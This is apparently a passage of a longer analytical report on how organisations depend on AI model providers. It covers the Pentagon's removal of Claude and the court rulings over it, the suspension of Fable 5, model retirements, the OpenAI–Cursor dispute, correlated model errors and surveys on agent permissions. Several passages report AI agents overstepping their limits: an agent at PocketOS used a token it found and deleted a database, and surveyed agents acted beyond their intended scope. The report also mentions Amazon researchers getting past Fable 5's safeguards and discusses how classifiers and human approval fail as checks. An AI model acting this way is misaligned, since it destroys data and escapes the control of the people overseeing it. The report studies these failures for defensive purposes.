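The Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge the designations in different courts, suing in both on 9 March. On 26 March Lin ruled for the company in California, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026). That ruling didn't stop the phase-out, because on 8 April the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. The court weighed limited financial harm to one company against having judges manage the military's AI supply during a war.

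Lin's final ruling on 27 August went further, finding that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, denied it a fair process and misused the law. The government's only written justification was a four-page memo that came after two of the three actions it was meant to justify. The memo relied on the claim that Anthropic could access Claude after the Pentagon installed it, which the government abandoned in court.

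On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation 2–1. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a law firm's commentary, the majority held that the government didn't need to show malice. It was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates. The majority also cited occasions when Claude had refused government requests, though Anthropic had since resolved those refusals.

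The two courts agreed that Anthropic couldn't change a model already running on Pentagon networks. They differed over the influence a provider keeps through training and updates. If the Pentagon tests each update before installing it, it can reject one as it would a pull request. But testing can miss a fault in a model whose workings nobody fully understands, so the majority's concern has some basis. That concern applies equally to OpenAI, Google and xAI. The government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so the only difference was distrust of Anthropic.

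On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*), and by 20 November the court had not decided. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the rehearing because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are weak evidence for a prediction, and appeals courts rarely grant such requests.

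A final victory for Anthropic wouldn't put Claude back on military networks, because even Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose its own vendor. It would matter more to contractors, who risk breaching their federal contracts if they use Anthropic's models for that work.

### Why the removal took seven months and still succeeded

The Pentagon could probably have switched Claude off in a day. Salesforce cancelled every Drift token about that fast, and its customers could carry on without the chat product while they dealt with the stolen data. The Pentagon needed seven months because it wanted the work to continue, and the work depended on prompts, approvals and habits built around one model. Little of the delay came from Claude having permission to change anything. If Claude had also updated records in Maven, the department would have had to cancel Claude's credentials and check the changes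 it had made.

The department also had advantages that most organisations lack. Its leaders could order thousands of people to comply, and one official said staff did so because nobody wanted to end their career over it. A rival provider was ready within hours. A hospital with two IT staff could face the same rebuilding work without these advantages, and might reasonably decide to stay with its provider after a dispute.

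Michael concludes that the Pentagon should never have relied on a single model. Having several models will help only if the department tests its workflows on more than one. If every prompt in Maven now suits only ChatGPT, having Grok and Gemini under contract will make the next removal only slightly easier.

The department's reliance on AI models has probably grown in the meantime. Another official told Vincent that he does not let staff bring him work unless they have run it through AI at least once. The Pentagon could leave Anthropic because OpenAI, Google and xAI were selling something similar. If it were ordered to stop using language models altogether, that official's team would have to use Excel instead.

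## One model family in many organisations

While the Pentagon was removing Claude, other parts of the American government were adopting it. Business Today (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that around 500 federal, state and local government organisations use the model, but notes that the company's figures have not been independently verified. IT contractors, software companies and cloud platforms also supply Claude to their own customers. An organisation that picks a popular model therefore depends on the same provider as many others, and its agents may have the same faults as theirs.

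### Where organisations get Claude

Amazon, Google and Microsoft all offer Claude through their cloud platforms, even though Google sells a rival model, Gemini. A company that already rents servers from one of them can use Claude without dealing with Anthropic directly.

IT contractors bring Claude into banks and other regulated businesses. Anthropic promotes two such partnerships on the page that carries its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Tata Consultancy Services is to give Claude to 50,000 of its employees in 56 countries and build products on it for clients in finance, healthcare and government. DXC, another large IT services company, is to integrate Claude into systems that banks and airlines rely on. DXC's work probably matters more for access, because it would connect Claude to a bank's working systems. Both announcements describe plans,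 and Anthropic has an interest in appearing widely used.

Claude also runs inside other companies' products. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Ends Cursor Partnership Over SpaceX Buyout* reports that a large share of Cursor's usage runs on Claude models. Cursor is the coding tool PocketOS was using when it lost its database.

OpenAI's GPT models reach organisations in similar ways. Klarna's support assistant runs on one, Cursor offers them alongside Claude, and the Pentagon moved work to them after the ban. Among the cases so far, Gemini is most clearly established in the federal government, where Google charges 47 cents per department.

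### What a customer count includes

Anthropic's evidence of success in government includes a four-week pilot in which 71% of 34 developers from ten Utah state agencies reported saving at least 20 hours. If all ten agencies are among the 500, those 34 people account for ten organisations, whereas a department where thousands of staff use Claude every day would count as one.

The count also doesn't distinguish chat tools from agents. Suppose 400 of the 500 organisations only let staff ask questions in a browser, 80 have connected Claude to records it can read, and 20 let it change something. Anthropic could truthfully report 500 customers, but only 20 would have given Claude write access, and fewer might have left that access in place between tasks. Anthropic's statement that it had deployed Claude Fable 5 to "hundreds of millions of people" has the same problem. The model was three days old,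 so the number probably includes everyone who could have selected it.

Customer counts can also be too low. A bank that gets Claude through a contractor, or a car-rental software firm that gets it through Cursor, may not appear in Anthropic's count. Market-share estimates based on card payments have the same gap, because they record only what businesses pay a provider directly. Surveys can cover indirect use, but some of the firms that publish them have a financial interest. Menlo Ventures, for example, holds shares in Anthropic.

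Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, put OpenAI's share of the business at 5%, but news reports differ on what that figure measures. Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* (2026) gives it as 5% of customers, while Free Press Journal gives it as 5% of traffic. If GPT users were mostly large companies running agents all night, they could be 5% of customers and a much larger share of traffic. Truell was also reassuring people that losing OpenAI's models would hardly matter, so he had reason to choose the smaller number.

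A count of credentials with write access by model family would be more informative, but the model providers probably couldn't produce one. Anthropic can tell that a customer's program offers Claude a tool called "update_record", but not whether the tool changes a live database or a test copy. Only the deploying organisation knows that, and many have not listed the credentials their agents use.

### Eighteen days without Fable 5

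On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one model in two versions. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of security partners. At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on 12 June, Anthropic received a government order to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using either version inside or outside the United States. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that an American official confirmed the order came from the Commerce Department.

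According to CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026), Anthropic chose to disable both models for everyone, although the government had not ordered a general shutdown. The company did so because the order took effect immediately and it had no reliable way to check users' nationality. American customers therefore lost access too, including those who used the models through Amazon's cloud. Anthropic's other models kept working.

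The government acted after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), their method got the model to identify some software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic says that every other model it tested, including older ones of its own and two of OpenAI's, could write the same demonstration. If so, removing Fable 5 did little to limit attackers. The government's letter gave no details of its concern, so the public account of the evidence comes largely from Anthropic, which lost business because of the removal.

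On 26 June the government allowed a set of American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 the next day, first in its own products and then on the three cloud platforms.

For customers, this was an outage of about 18 days, though no machine had failed. The harm was probably limited, because few organisations can build much on a model in three days, and most could go back to Claude Opus 4.8. An unattended agent set to use only Fable 5 would have stopped, but its credentials for the customer's systems would still have worked. A similar order against every Claude model would have been far more serious, because it would have disrupted coding tools, contractors and government offices on the same evening.

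Moving to another provider wouldn't have removed the risk. NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) reports that OpenAI complied with a similar government request when it launched GPT-5.6 that month, limiting the first release to a small group of trusted partners. All three providers discussed here are American, so one government can put pressure on all of them.

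Central control would also let a provider withdraw a model everywhere within hours if it learned that the model had begun deleting customers' files, much as Salesforce cancelled every Drift token. Nobody could do that with a model whose weights, the numbers set in training that determine its answers, are free to download.

### Changes the customer doesn't choose

Fable 5 came back with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic trained it to block the method in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier does this more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. A flagged request goes to Opus 4.8, and the user gets a notice.

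Passing flagged requests to an older model works well for a person at a keyboard, who can rephrase the request. An agent may make 200 requests to finish one job. If each request independently has a 1% chance of being wrongly flagged, there is an 87% chance that the older model handles at least one step. The job may still turn out fine. But a company that tested its agent in the first three days, found it reliable and changed nothing would now be running a mixture of two models, and at night there might be nobody reading the notices.

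Anthropic also required customers to let it keep their Fable 5 data for 30 days so that it could study attempts to get around the safeguards. It acknowledges that this creates real difficulties with customers. A hospital whose rules forbid outside companies from keeping patient data that long would have to stay on an older model or change its rules.

Providers can also change the instructions that accompany a model in their own apps. Willison (2026), a developer who writes about AI models, reproduces a passage from Anthropic's instructions for Claude Opus 5. It gives the dates of the suspension and includes an instruction to confirm them accurately if asked, because the events came after the model's training data ended. This instruction is harmless, but a badly worded one would reach every user of the app just as quickly. Businesses that connect their own agents to the model normally write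 their own instructions, so they are less exposed to such a change.

Retirement is the most predictable of these changes. OpenAI has scheduled the shutdown of GPT-5, o3 and several related models for 11 December 2026. According to TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026), a guide for system administrators, OpenAI gave six months' notice on 11 June. Requests to the old models will return an error, because OpenAI won't redirect them to a newer one. Versions that customers have fine-tuned, meaning trained further on their own examples, will stop working on the same day.

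TecAdmin says that changing the model's name is enough for most programs. But a program that asks GPT-5 for "minimal" reasoning has to use another setting, because the replacements don't offer that one. A company that sorts incoming mail with GPT-5 mini, sending it a billion tokens a month and getting 100 million back, pays $450 a month. OpenAI's recommended replacement would cost $1,500 for the same volume. A smaller new model would cost $150, but the company would have to check that it sorts the mail as well as GPT-5 mini does.

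### OpenAI and Cursor

Customers can also lose a model because of a dispute between two companies. SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor on 14 August 2026. Two weeks later OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying models to Cursor, proposed 12 November as the last day, and said Cursor would get no future models. Its contract gave it a limited time to cancel after a change of ownership. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, OpenAI said it could not be confident SpaceX would respect its terms of service, because Elon Musk's companies had broken contracts before. Musk had admitted in court that xAI, now part of SpaceX, had used OpenAI's output to train its own models.

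Cursor's users had not caused this, but they had a partial workaround. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026) explains that developers could enter their own OpenAI key and keep using GPT for chat and for agent tasks they started themselves. The key would not have worked for background agents, automations or Cursor's command-line tool, which can all run unattended. Companies that had handed the most work to unattended GPT agents would therefore have had the most to rebuild, and developers who only asked questions would have lost almost nothing.

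The cut-off never happened. OpenAI extended the deadline when it arrived, and on 2 December the two companies announced a new agreement, according to *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026). The tool, which SpaceX had just renamed Grok Build, now offers the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra, which OpenAI had said in August it would withhold. The agreement adds protections on how SpaceX and its customers may use the models' output. Neither company disclosed the financial terms, according to a Reuters report carried by The Standard, *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026).

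A company that spent the autumn moving its background agents to another model did not need to, because the cut-off did not go ahead. It did learn whether it could move, which may be useful in the next dispute. Anthropic promised in August to increase the computing power behind Claude in Cursor, so a cut-off would probably have moved some of the displaced work to Claude, which already had a large share of such work.

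### One hundred organisations and a 1% fault

Suppose 100 organisations each run an agent, and each faces a 1% chance this year of a serious fault in the model, such as a tendency to delete records when a particular error message appears. If every organisation uses a different model and the faults are unrelated, the expected number of organisations affected is 100 × 0.01, or 1. The standard deviation, which measures how far the number typically is from that average, is √(100 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 1. There is a 37% chance that no organisation is affected, and less than a 1% chance that five or more are.

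If all 100 organisations use the same model, they share its faults, so in any year either all of them fail or none do. With a 1% chance of a fault each year, the expected number of failures is still 1 a year, but the standard deviation is 100 × √(0.01 × 0.99), or about 10.

Between these extremes, the organisations might divide equally among several model families whose faults are unrelated.

| Model families | Organisations on each | Expected number hit | Standard deviation | Chance that at least one is hit |
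|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1 | 9.9 | 1% |
| 2 | 50 | 1 | 7.0 | 2% |
| 4 | 25 | 1 | 5.0 | 4% |
| 10 | 10 | 1 | 3.1 | 10% |
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 63% |

Moving from one model family to three or four, roughly the number of leading providers, therefore cuts the standard deviation by about half. It also makes at least one failure more likely in any given year, but each failure would be smaller.

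Using different models does not lower any single organisation's risk, which is 1% in every row. A manager who chose a weaker model to add variety would leave their own organisation worse off, and the benefit would go to whoever has to deal with all the failures, such as an insurer or a government. If a specialist firm can restore three databases a week, one failure takes it a few days, but if 100 organisations lost their databases at once, the last would wait 33 weeks.

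One advantage of sharing a model is that the first organisation to report a fault may warn the rest, and the provider can correct it for all of them with one update. If 100 organisations used 100 different models, each fault would have to be found and repaired separately. Sharing helps when a fault appears gradually, but not when every agent receives the same error message on the same morning.

### Whether different models make the same mistakes

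The table assumes that different families have unrelated faults. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption with two large sets of answers to multiple-choice questions, one from 71 models and one from 349. It compared models in pairs, using only the questions that both got wrong. In the smaller set, each question had three wrong answers, so two models guessing at random would pick the same one a third of the time. The models did so 60% of the time. In the larger set, where most questions had more options, they agreed 42% of the time, against about 13% by chance. An earlier paper, *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (Bradley, 2024), also found that models' wrong answers were related, and used the pattern to sort models into families.

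Models from the same company made more similar errors. On the smaller set, though, coming from the same company raised a pair's agreement by only about two percentage points, and accuracy mattered more. The more accurate both models were, the more often they made the same mistake, even when they came from different companies. An organisation that adds a second top provider as a safeguard may therefore gain less protection than it hopes.

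The finding that models make similar errors is solid, but the tests may exaggerate how much this similarity rises with accuracy. Accurate models miss few easy questions, so the ones they both miss are hard and may contain one especially tempting wrong answer. Some exam questions also have a mistaken answer key, so two good models that both give the true answer would count as making the same error. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers as equal, though some are closer to the truth.

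More recently, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found a similar pattern in a specialised subject. Models that got a question about Colombian law wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Fifteen models with independent errors, each right 80% of the time, would have reached more than 99% by voting. At least one of the 15 had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but voting could not identify which one.

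This matters when companies use one model to check another, as they increasingly do with code. Kim and colleagues had a strong model grade other models' answers. It marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have made the same mistake, so it overrated models weaker than itself, especially those from its own company. If a Claude agent writes a change and another Claude reviews it, the reviewer may well miss what the author missed. A GPT reviewer is probably somewhat better, and a person who knows the system may notice something that both models overlook.

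Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring, where shared errors affect the people being judged. They had 20 models score 60 CVs against job descriptions, and let each employer interview the top quarter. If 20 employers ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none. If all 20 used the same model, the same 25% of applicants would get every interview and the other 75% would get none. Some of the excluded applicants may have been poor candidates for any employer, so these exclusions may not all be mistakes.

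In the second simulation, each firm could hire only one person and applicants could choose among offers. Applicants who found jobs did best when every firm used the same model, because the favoured applicants had many offers to choose from. Firms did best when they used the newest models, because they gained more from accuracy than from variety. Each firm therefore has a good reason to buy one of the leading models, which would leave the market with little variety.

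None of these experiments tested agents. Two models choosing the same wrong answer in an exam doesn't prove that two agents would delete the same database, so the 60% can't be used as the chance of failing together in the calculation for 100 organisations. The evidence supports only the weaker conclusion that the true spread of failures lies between what independent models and one shared model would produce.

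### What the copies share and what they don't

Copies of a model in separate organisations have the same weights, and therefore the same tendencies. If Claude tends to rebuild a broken system from scratch, it will tend to do so at both a bank and a car-rental firm. The copies do not share credentials, memory or instructions, so the bank's agent can't open the car-rental firm's database, has no record of what the other agent did, and follows rules that the bank wrote. Their credentials are in one place only when a shared vendor holds them, as Drift did.

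The differences also limit how far a shared fault can spread. Suppose all 100 organisations use one model with the 1% fault, but 30 of them require a person's approval before an agent deletes anything, and that person actually reads the request. In a bad year, the fault then affects 70 organisations instead of 100. The expected number falls to 0.7 and the standard deviation to about 7, which is almost the same standard deviation as if the 100 had split evenly between two unrelated models. Each of the 30 can add the approval step without waiting for anyone else to change provider.

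## How typical these cases are: surveys and usage records

The example of 100 organisations assumed that 30 of them require a person's approval before an agent deletes anything. Nobody has counted the real number, but model providers can see part of the answer in their own records. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, published on 18 February 2026, is the largest study of such records so far.

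### A million tool calls

Anthropic drew a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from customers' traffic on its public API. A tool call is a single request by the model to use a tool, for instance to read a file or send an email. Claude read each call with its context, including the customer's instructions, and judged how risky the action was and whether a person was involved. Anthropic's researchers could not read the customers' data because of privacy rules, so they checked Claude's judgements against internal data where possible.

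By this method, 80% of the calls came from agents that seemed to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a human approval requirement. In 73% of the calls, a person seemed to be involved in some way. Only 0.8% of the actions looked irreversible (for example, sending an email to a customer).

The 73% is an upper bound. In Anthropic's manual checks, Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involvement, but it sometimes found involvement where there was none. For example, when an agent is moderating a message that a person wrote, Claude can mistake the message for an instruction. Being in the loop "in some way" also covers much more than approving an action before it happens. Humans were involved in 67% of calls on the most complex tasks and 87% on the simplest, such as editing a line of code.

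The 0.8% amounts to about 8,000 calls. Claude had to guess from the request alone whether an action could be reversed. A deletion at Railway, PocketOS's host, could be instant or delayed, and a record of the call might not show which.

Counting calls also gives more weight to agents that make many of them. If a coding agent makes 500 calls a day and a shop's refund agent makes 20, the coding agent is 25 times as likely to appear in the sample, though the refund agent may have more consequential access. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls, probably in part for this reason.

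Anthropic sees only its own models' traffic, and it can't see what an API customer's software does after a call. A person may review the result before it takes effect, or a stock trade Claude ordered may have been simulated. Anthropic suspects that many of the riskiest-looking calls were security tests. The study also has no data on whose credentials the agents used or how long those credentials lasted, so it measures supervision better than it measures standing access.

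### How long people let Claude Code run

Anthropic can follow whole Claude Code sessions because the coding agent is its own product. At the time of the study, Claude Code asked before each action unless the user changed the settings. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run with full auto-approval about 20% of the time, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn is the stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping. Anthropic interprets the higher rate as a shift from approving each step to monitoring the work and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but people can interrupt only what they are watching, and the deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds. Anthropic also acknowledges that experienced users may interrupt more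 because they attempt harder tasks.

Experience may not explain the whole rise in auto-approval. The figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time the study appeared had averaged about five a day. People who use a coding agent that heavily may have been more willing than others to auto-approve its actions from the start.

The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The longest one in a thousand turns grew from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then shortened somewhat. Anthropic's possible explanations for the later fall include new users, who doubled the user base between January and mid-February, and a return from holiday projects to more tightly defined work. These figures come from interactive sessions, so they leave out unattended agents like Stripe's minions.

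In 12% of the cases where Claude stopped on its own, it did so to ask for a missing credential or other access. PocketOS's agent, also a Claude model, had the same problem but used a token it had found instead of asking.

### What a click on "allow" is worth

From 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans now start by default in "auto mode", in which an automated classifier checks each action. It allows safe actions and blocks those it judges destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains the decision with newer data on what users had been doing.

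Users had been approving 97% of permission requests. By June 2026, about half of the people using the command-line version had written a rule that let the agent run certain commands without asking, and nearly all of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. Such a rule gives the agent standing access to whatever the developer's login can reach, until the developer edits the settings. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips the permission prompts.

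Most requests are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. To test attention directly, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 testers for a coding study and replace one request in each session with a plainly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, which supports NIST's warning about careless clicking.

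The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers refused only six that it had let through, so using both would have blocked 943. Willison accepts that tired users make poor reviewers but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands got past the classifier.

The testers probably did worse than a developer would at work, since they had no code of their own to lose. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to favour auto mode. It reports that, among its Team and Enterprise customers, developers who use auto mode ship about 25% more pull requests. It also reports on real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of these, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

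Independent research also finds that approval is a weak check. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's work. People who wrote rules in advance blocked less overreach than those who approved each action or left the decision to a model. Most of the overreaching actions had explicit approval from a person at the time.

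Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026, many of them found through the researchers' own network, and then surveyed 115. Respondents said they considered how risky an action was, whether it fitted the task, and where the agent was running. They said they were most reluctant to allow destructive actions or access to sensitive data. These are people's own descriptions of their decisions, and they may decide differently when tired. The researchers therefore advise against treating repeated approval as a lasting preference. A "don't ask again" button does this when it turns one click into a permanent permission.

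Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tested five commercial agents from OpenAI and Anthropic in May and June. Users mostly had to choose between constant approval requests and an automated reviewer that they could neither inspect nor adjust. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode asked for approval of every action that a permission policy covered, and the researchers found no way to approve actions in advance. In its agent mode, which controls a remote browser, they couldn't set any permissions for the browser.

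This evidence mainly concerns coding agents, and much of it comes from artificial tasks. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of developers, says that research on how people oversee AI at work is only beginning.

### Agents that companies build for themselves

The agents that companies build for their own use seem to work under closer supervision. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, surveyed 306 people who build agents and interviewed 20 teams between April and November 2025. Their main results come from the 86 survey responses about systems in production or on trial. Of the 60 people who answered a question about autonomy, 68% said their agent takes at most ten steps before a person intervenes.

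The teams interviewed limit their agents' access in different ways. One team's agent investigates faults in live systems but has read-only access, so it writes a bug report and an engineer makes the repair. Others let an agent make changes in an isolated environment and run automated checks before its work reaches production, much as at Stripe. In 16 of the 20 cases, people had set the order of tasks in advance. About half of the surveyed agents serve a company's own employees, and several teams had started with internal users because mistakes there do less harm.

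A ten-step limit protects against an agent that wanders off its task, but less well against a single destructive command. Pan and colleagues recruited respondents through Berkeley events, professional networks and social media, which probably over-represented experienced teams, and they caution against treating their percentages as industry-wide estimates. The data is about a year old.

Products on sale appear to allow more independence. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 prominent agents, using public information and correspondence with developers, and rates their autonomy on a scale up to 5, the level that needs the least human involvement. Chat agents fall between levels 1 and 3, while browser agents reach 4 or 5. Business agents are at level 1 or 2 while a customer is designing them and between 3 and 5 once they are in use, so a manager who tries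 one out may supervise it much more closely than anyone does later.

The Index describes what products allow, but a customer can often set tighter limits. Its researchers gave companies four weeks to correct their entries. By publication, 23% had replied, and only four companies had sent substantive comments.

### Tools that read and tools that write

Public tool collections offer another way to estimate how many agents can change things. Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic released in November 2024. Under MCP, a program called a server offers tools to any compatible agent. Stein, who works at the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, collected 177,436 public tools for *How are AI agents used?* (2026) and had Claude sort them by whether they read data, analyse it or act on something outside the agent.

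Tools that let an agent change something, rather than only read, made up 36% of published tools but 65% of downloads. Their share of downloads was 27% in November 2024, and tools that control a whole browser or computer account for much of the increase.

These shares don't directly measure write access. Stein had download figures for only about a fifth of the servers, and each figure counts installations, whether or not an agent ever used the tool. A developer who installs the same browser tool on a fresh machine every working day adds about 20 downloads a month. "Action" includes both editing a file on a laptop and sending money. Stein suggests that the data may mostly show what developers are trying out.

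The counts also differ on what the tools are for. Stein found that 67% serve software development, but Tang, Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol*, found that 85% serve other fields. They took 1,328,233 tools from the source code of servers listed in 17 marketplaces, the largest of them Chinese. Stein started mainly from GitHub projects with at least one star and matched each tool to an occupation. A tool that queries a sales database could count as computing under one scheme and as sales under the other. Both samples are large, so the gap must come mostly from where the researchers looked and how they defined categories.

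A server can label a tool as read-only or destructive, but these labels are often missing or meaningless. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) examined 98,291 tools from the official MCP registry on 27 July. About 34% had no label on whether they were destructive, and another 53% had one that meant nothing because the tool was also marked read-only. The remaining 13% had a usable label, including the 3% of all tools that were labeled destructive. Excluding one publisher that supplied many of the read-only tools cuts the 53% to 26%.

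In November 2026, *Ads for Agents* (2026) probed public servers for advertising, calling only tools that appeared to be read-only, touch no private data and cause no charges. About 39% of tools qualified, but for a third of those the only evidence was a verb such as "get" in the name. The other 61% include tools that read private records and tools with no clear signal, so they can't all be counted as tools that write.

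A published tool also does nothing until somebody connects it to an account. Often only the organisation that connects it knows what the credential allows, which is why much of the evidence on permissions comes from surveys.

### Three surveys and their sponsors

The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that promotes good security practice, surveyed IT and security professionals online in January 2026 and received 228 responses (Baron, 2026). Aembit, which sells software that manages agents' access to other systems, paid for the survey and helped write the questions, but the Alliance's analysts interpreted the answers. The survey report doesn't explain how the Alliance found its respondents.

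At most 82% of respondents can have agents in production, unless some skipped or misread a question, because 18% said they use no agents at all. When the survey asked which environments their agents interact with, 15% answered that they don't use agents in production, which would put the share at 85%. The most common environment was internal applications and interfaces, at 56%. The question didn't distinguish reading from writing.

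When asked what identity agents usually act under, 43% of respondents said a shared general service account, 36% said a dedicated identity, and 31% said a person's identity (respondents could choose several answers). A third didn't know how often agents' credentials change, and another 9% said rarely or never. Crane's forgotten token at PocketOS was therefore probably a common kind of lapse.

Baron also reports that 68% of organisations can't clearly tell agents' actions from people's. That overstates the survey answers, because it counts everyone who didn't choose "very clearly", including people who may have chosen the next option down. Similarly, 74% agreed that agents often get more access than they need, but most of them only "somewhat" agreed.

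Of the respondents, 29% were very confident that they could quickly revoke a misbehaving agent's permissions, and 7% had no clear way to do so. About half would disable the agent's identity or cancel its session tokens. This works well if the agent has its own account, but if 40 other programs share that account, disabling it stops them too.

The second survey comes from Enterprise Management Associates (EMA), a research firm, and Cequence Security, which sells protection for the interfaces that agents use to reach other software. According to TechFinitive's *Enterprises left exposed by AI agent access, study finds*, EMA surveyed 202 IT and security leaders. The article doesn't say how EMA recruited them or give the exact questions.

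In that survey, 94% were confident that their agents didn't have excessive access, but only 33% limited agents to the permissions a task needs. The rest relied on broad standing permissions, which they reviewed periodically, rarely or never. Cequence's co-founder calls such confidence a trap. Some of the gap may come from how respondents define excessive access, since a manager who reviews broad permissions every quarter may consider them appropriate.

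The survey found that 65% of respondents had seen an agent act outside its intended scope. TechFinitive says that "of those", 29% led to measurable harm and 36% were near misses. The two figures add up to 65%, so they are almost certainly shares of all respondents. That would mean 29% of the organisations suffered harm, not the roughly 19% that the article's wording implies.

An organisation counts towards the 65% after a single event, however many agents it runs. If each of 100 agents had an independent 1% yearly risk, the organisation would have a 63% chance of at least one event in a year. A high share of organisations can therefore be affected even if each agent rarely fails. The 65% also depends on what respondents counted as an event, which could range from an edit to the wrong file to a leak of customer data.

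### Excessive access and 4.5 times the incidents

The strongest claim about permissions comes from the third survey, by Teleport, which sells software for controlling access to companies' infrastructure. Teleport based its report on interviews in December 2025 with 205 security and platform leaders at companies with between 500 and 10,000 employees. InfoQ's *Teleport Report Finds Over-Privileged AI Systems Linked to Fourfold Rise* doesn't say how Teleport chose the interviewees. Of the organisations that gave AI broad permissions, 76% reported an incident, compared with 17% of those that gave it only the access a task needed.

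The ratio of the two shares is 4.5. Teleport presents this as 4.5 times as many incidents, but it is 4.5 times the share of organisations reporting any incident. The ratio is also imprecise. In the whole sample, 59% had experienced an AI-related incident or strongly suspected one. If every company fell into one of the two groups and the figures all use the same definition of an incident, about 60 companies had narrow permissions and about ten of those reported an incident. If three or four more of them had reported one, the ratio would be about 3.4.

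Broad access probably causes some incidents, because an agent without permission to delete a database can't delete it. But companies that grant broad access probably differ in other ways too. Suppose that 100 companies use AI heavily and 100 use it lightly. Heavy users have a 75% chance of an incident and light users 15%, whatever access they grant. If 80 of the heavy users grant broad access but only 20 of the light users do, the incident rate is 63% with broad access and 27% with narrow access. Broad access then appears to more than double the risk, though it has no effect in this example.

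This alone doesn't reach 4.5, so access may well matter too, but how people answer could explain some of the remaining gap. A security chief whose agent has just deleted something is likely to call its permissions too broad, while one whose identical agent has caused no trouble may call them appropriate. Other companies may have narrowed their permissions after an incident, which would make the effect look smaller than it is.

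InfoQ reports that Teleport considered other explanations, including the maturity of the organisation, and found the scope of access to be the strongest predictor. This doesn't show that broad access causes incidents. A company could get better evidence by giving narrow permissions to a randomly chosen half of its agents, leaving the others unchanged, and comparing incidents per thousand tasks. Teleport and Aembit both sell ways to narrow access, so their customers could run such a test.

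### Why one survey finds 22% and another 92%

Teleport found that 92% of its respondents' companies had AI running in production infrastructure. For July 2026, the US Census Bureau reported that 22% of American firms used AI in any business function, which includes asking a chatbot to draft an advertisement. Any firm with an agent uses AI, so on the Census figure at most about 22% of firms had one, unless some didn't recognise the AI inside software they had bought.

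Most of the difference comes from who answered. The Census figure counts all firms equally, and most American firms have fewer than 20 employees. Teleport surveyed only companies with at least 500 staff. For example, if 21% of 980 small firms and 80% of 20 large ones use AI, the overall figure is 22%, but a survey of only the large firms would give 80%.

The Alliance and EMA also surveyed security and IT staff, so their samples would miss nearly all firms too small to employ any. Within larger companies, these specialists may be more willing to answer a survey about agents' access if their company uses agents. Aembit's and Cequence's customers face the same questions, but a shop owner with no IT staff would probably never see the survey invitation.

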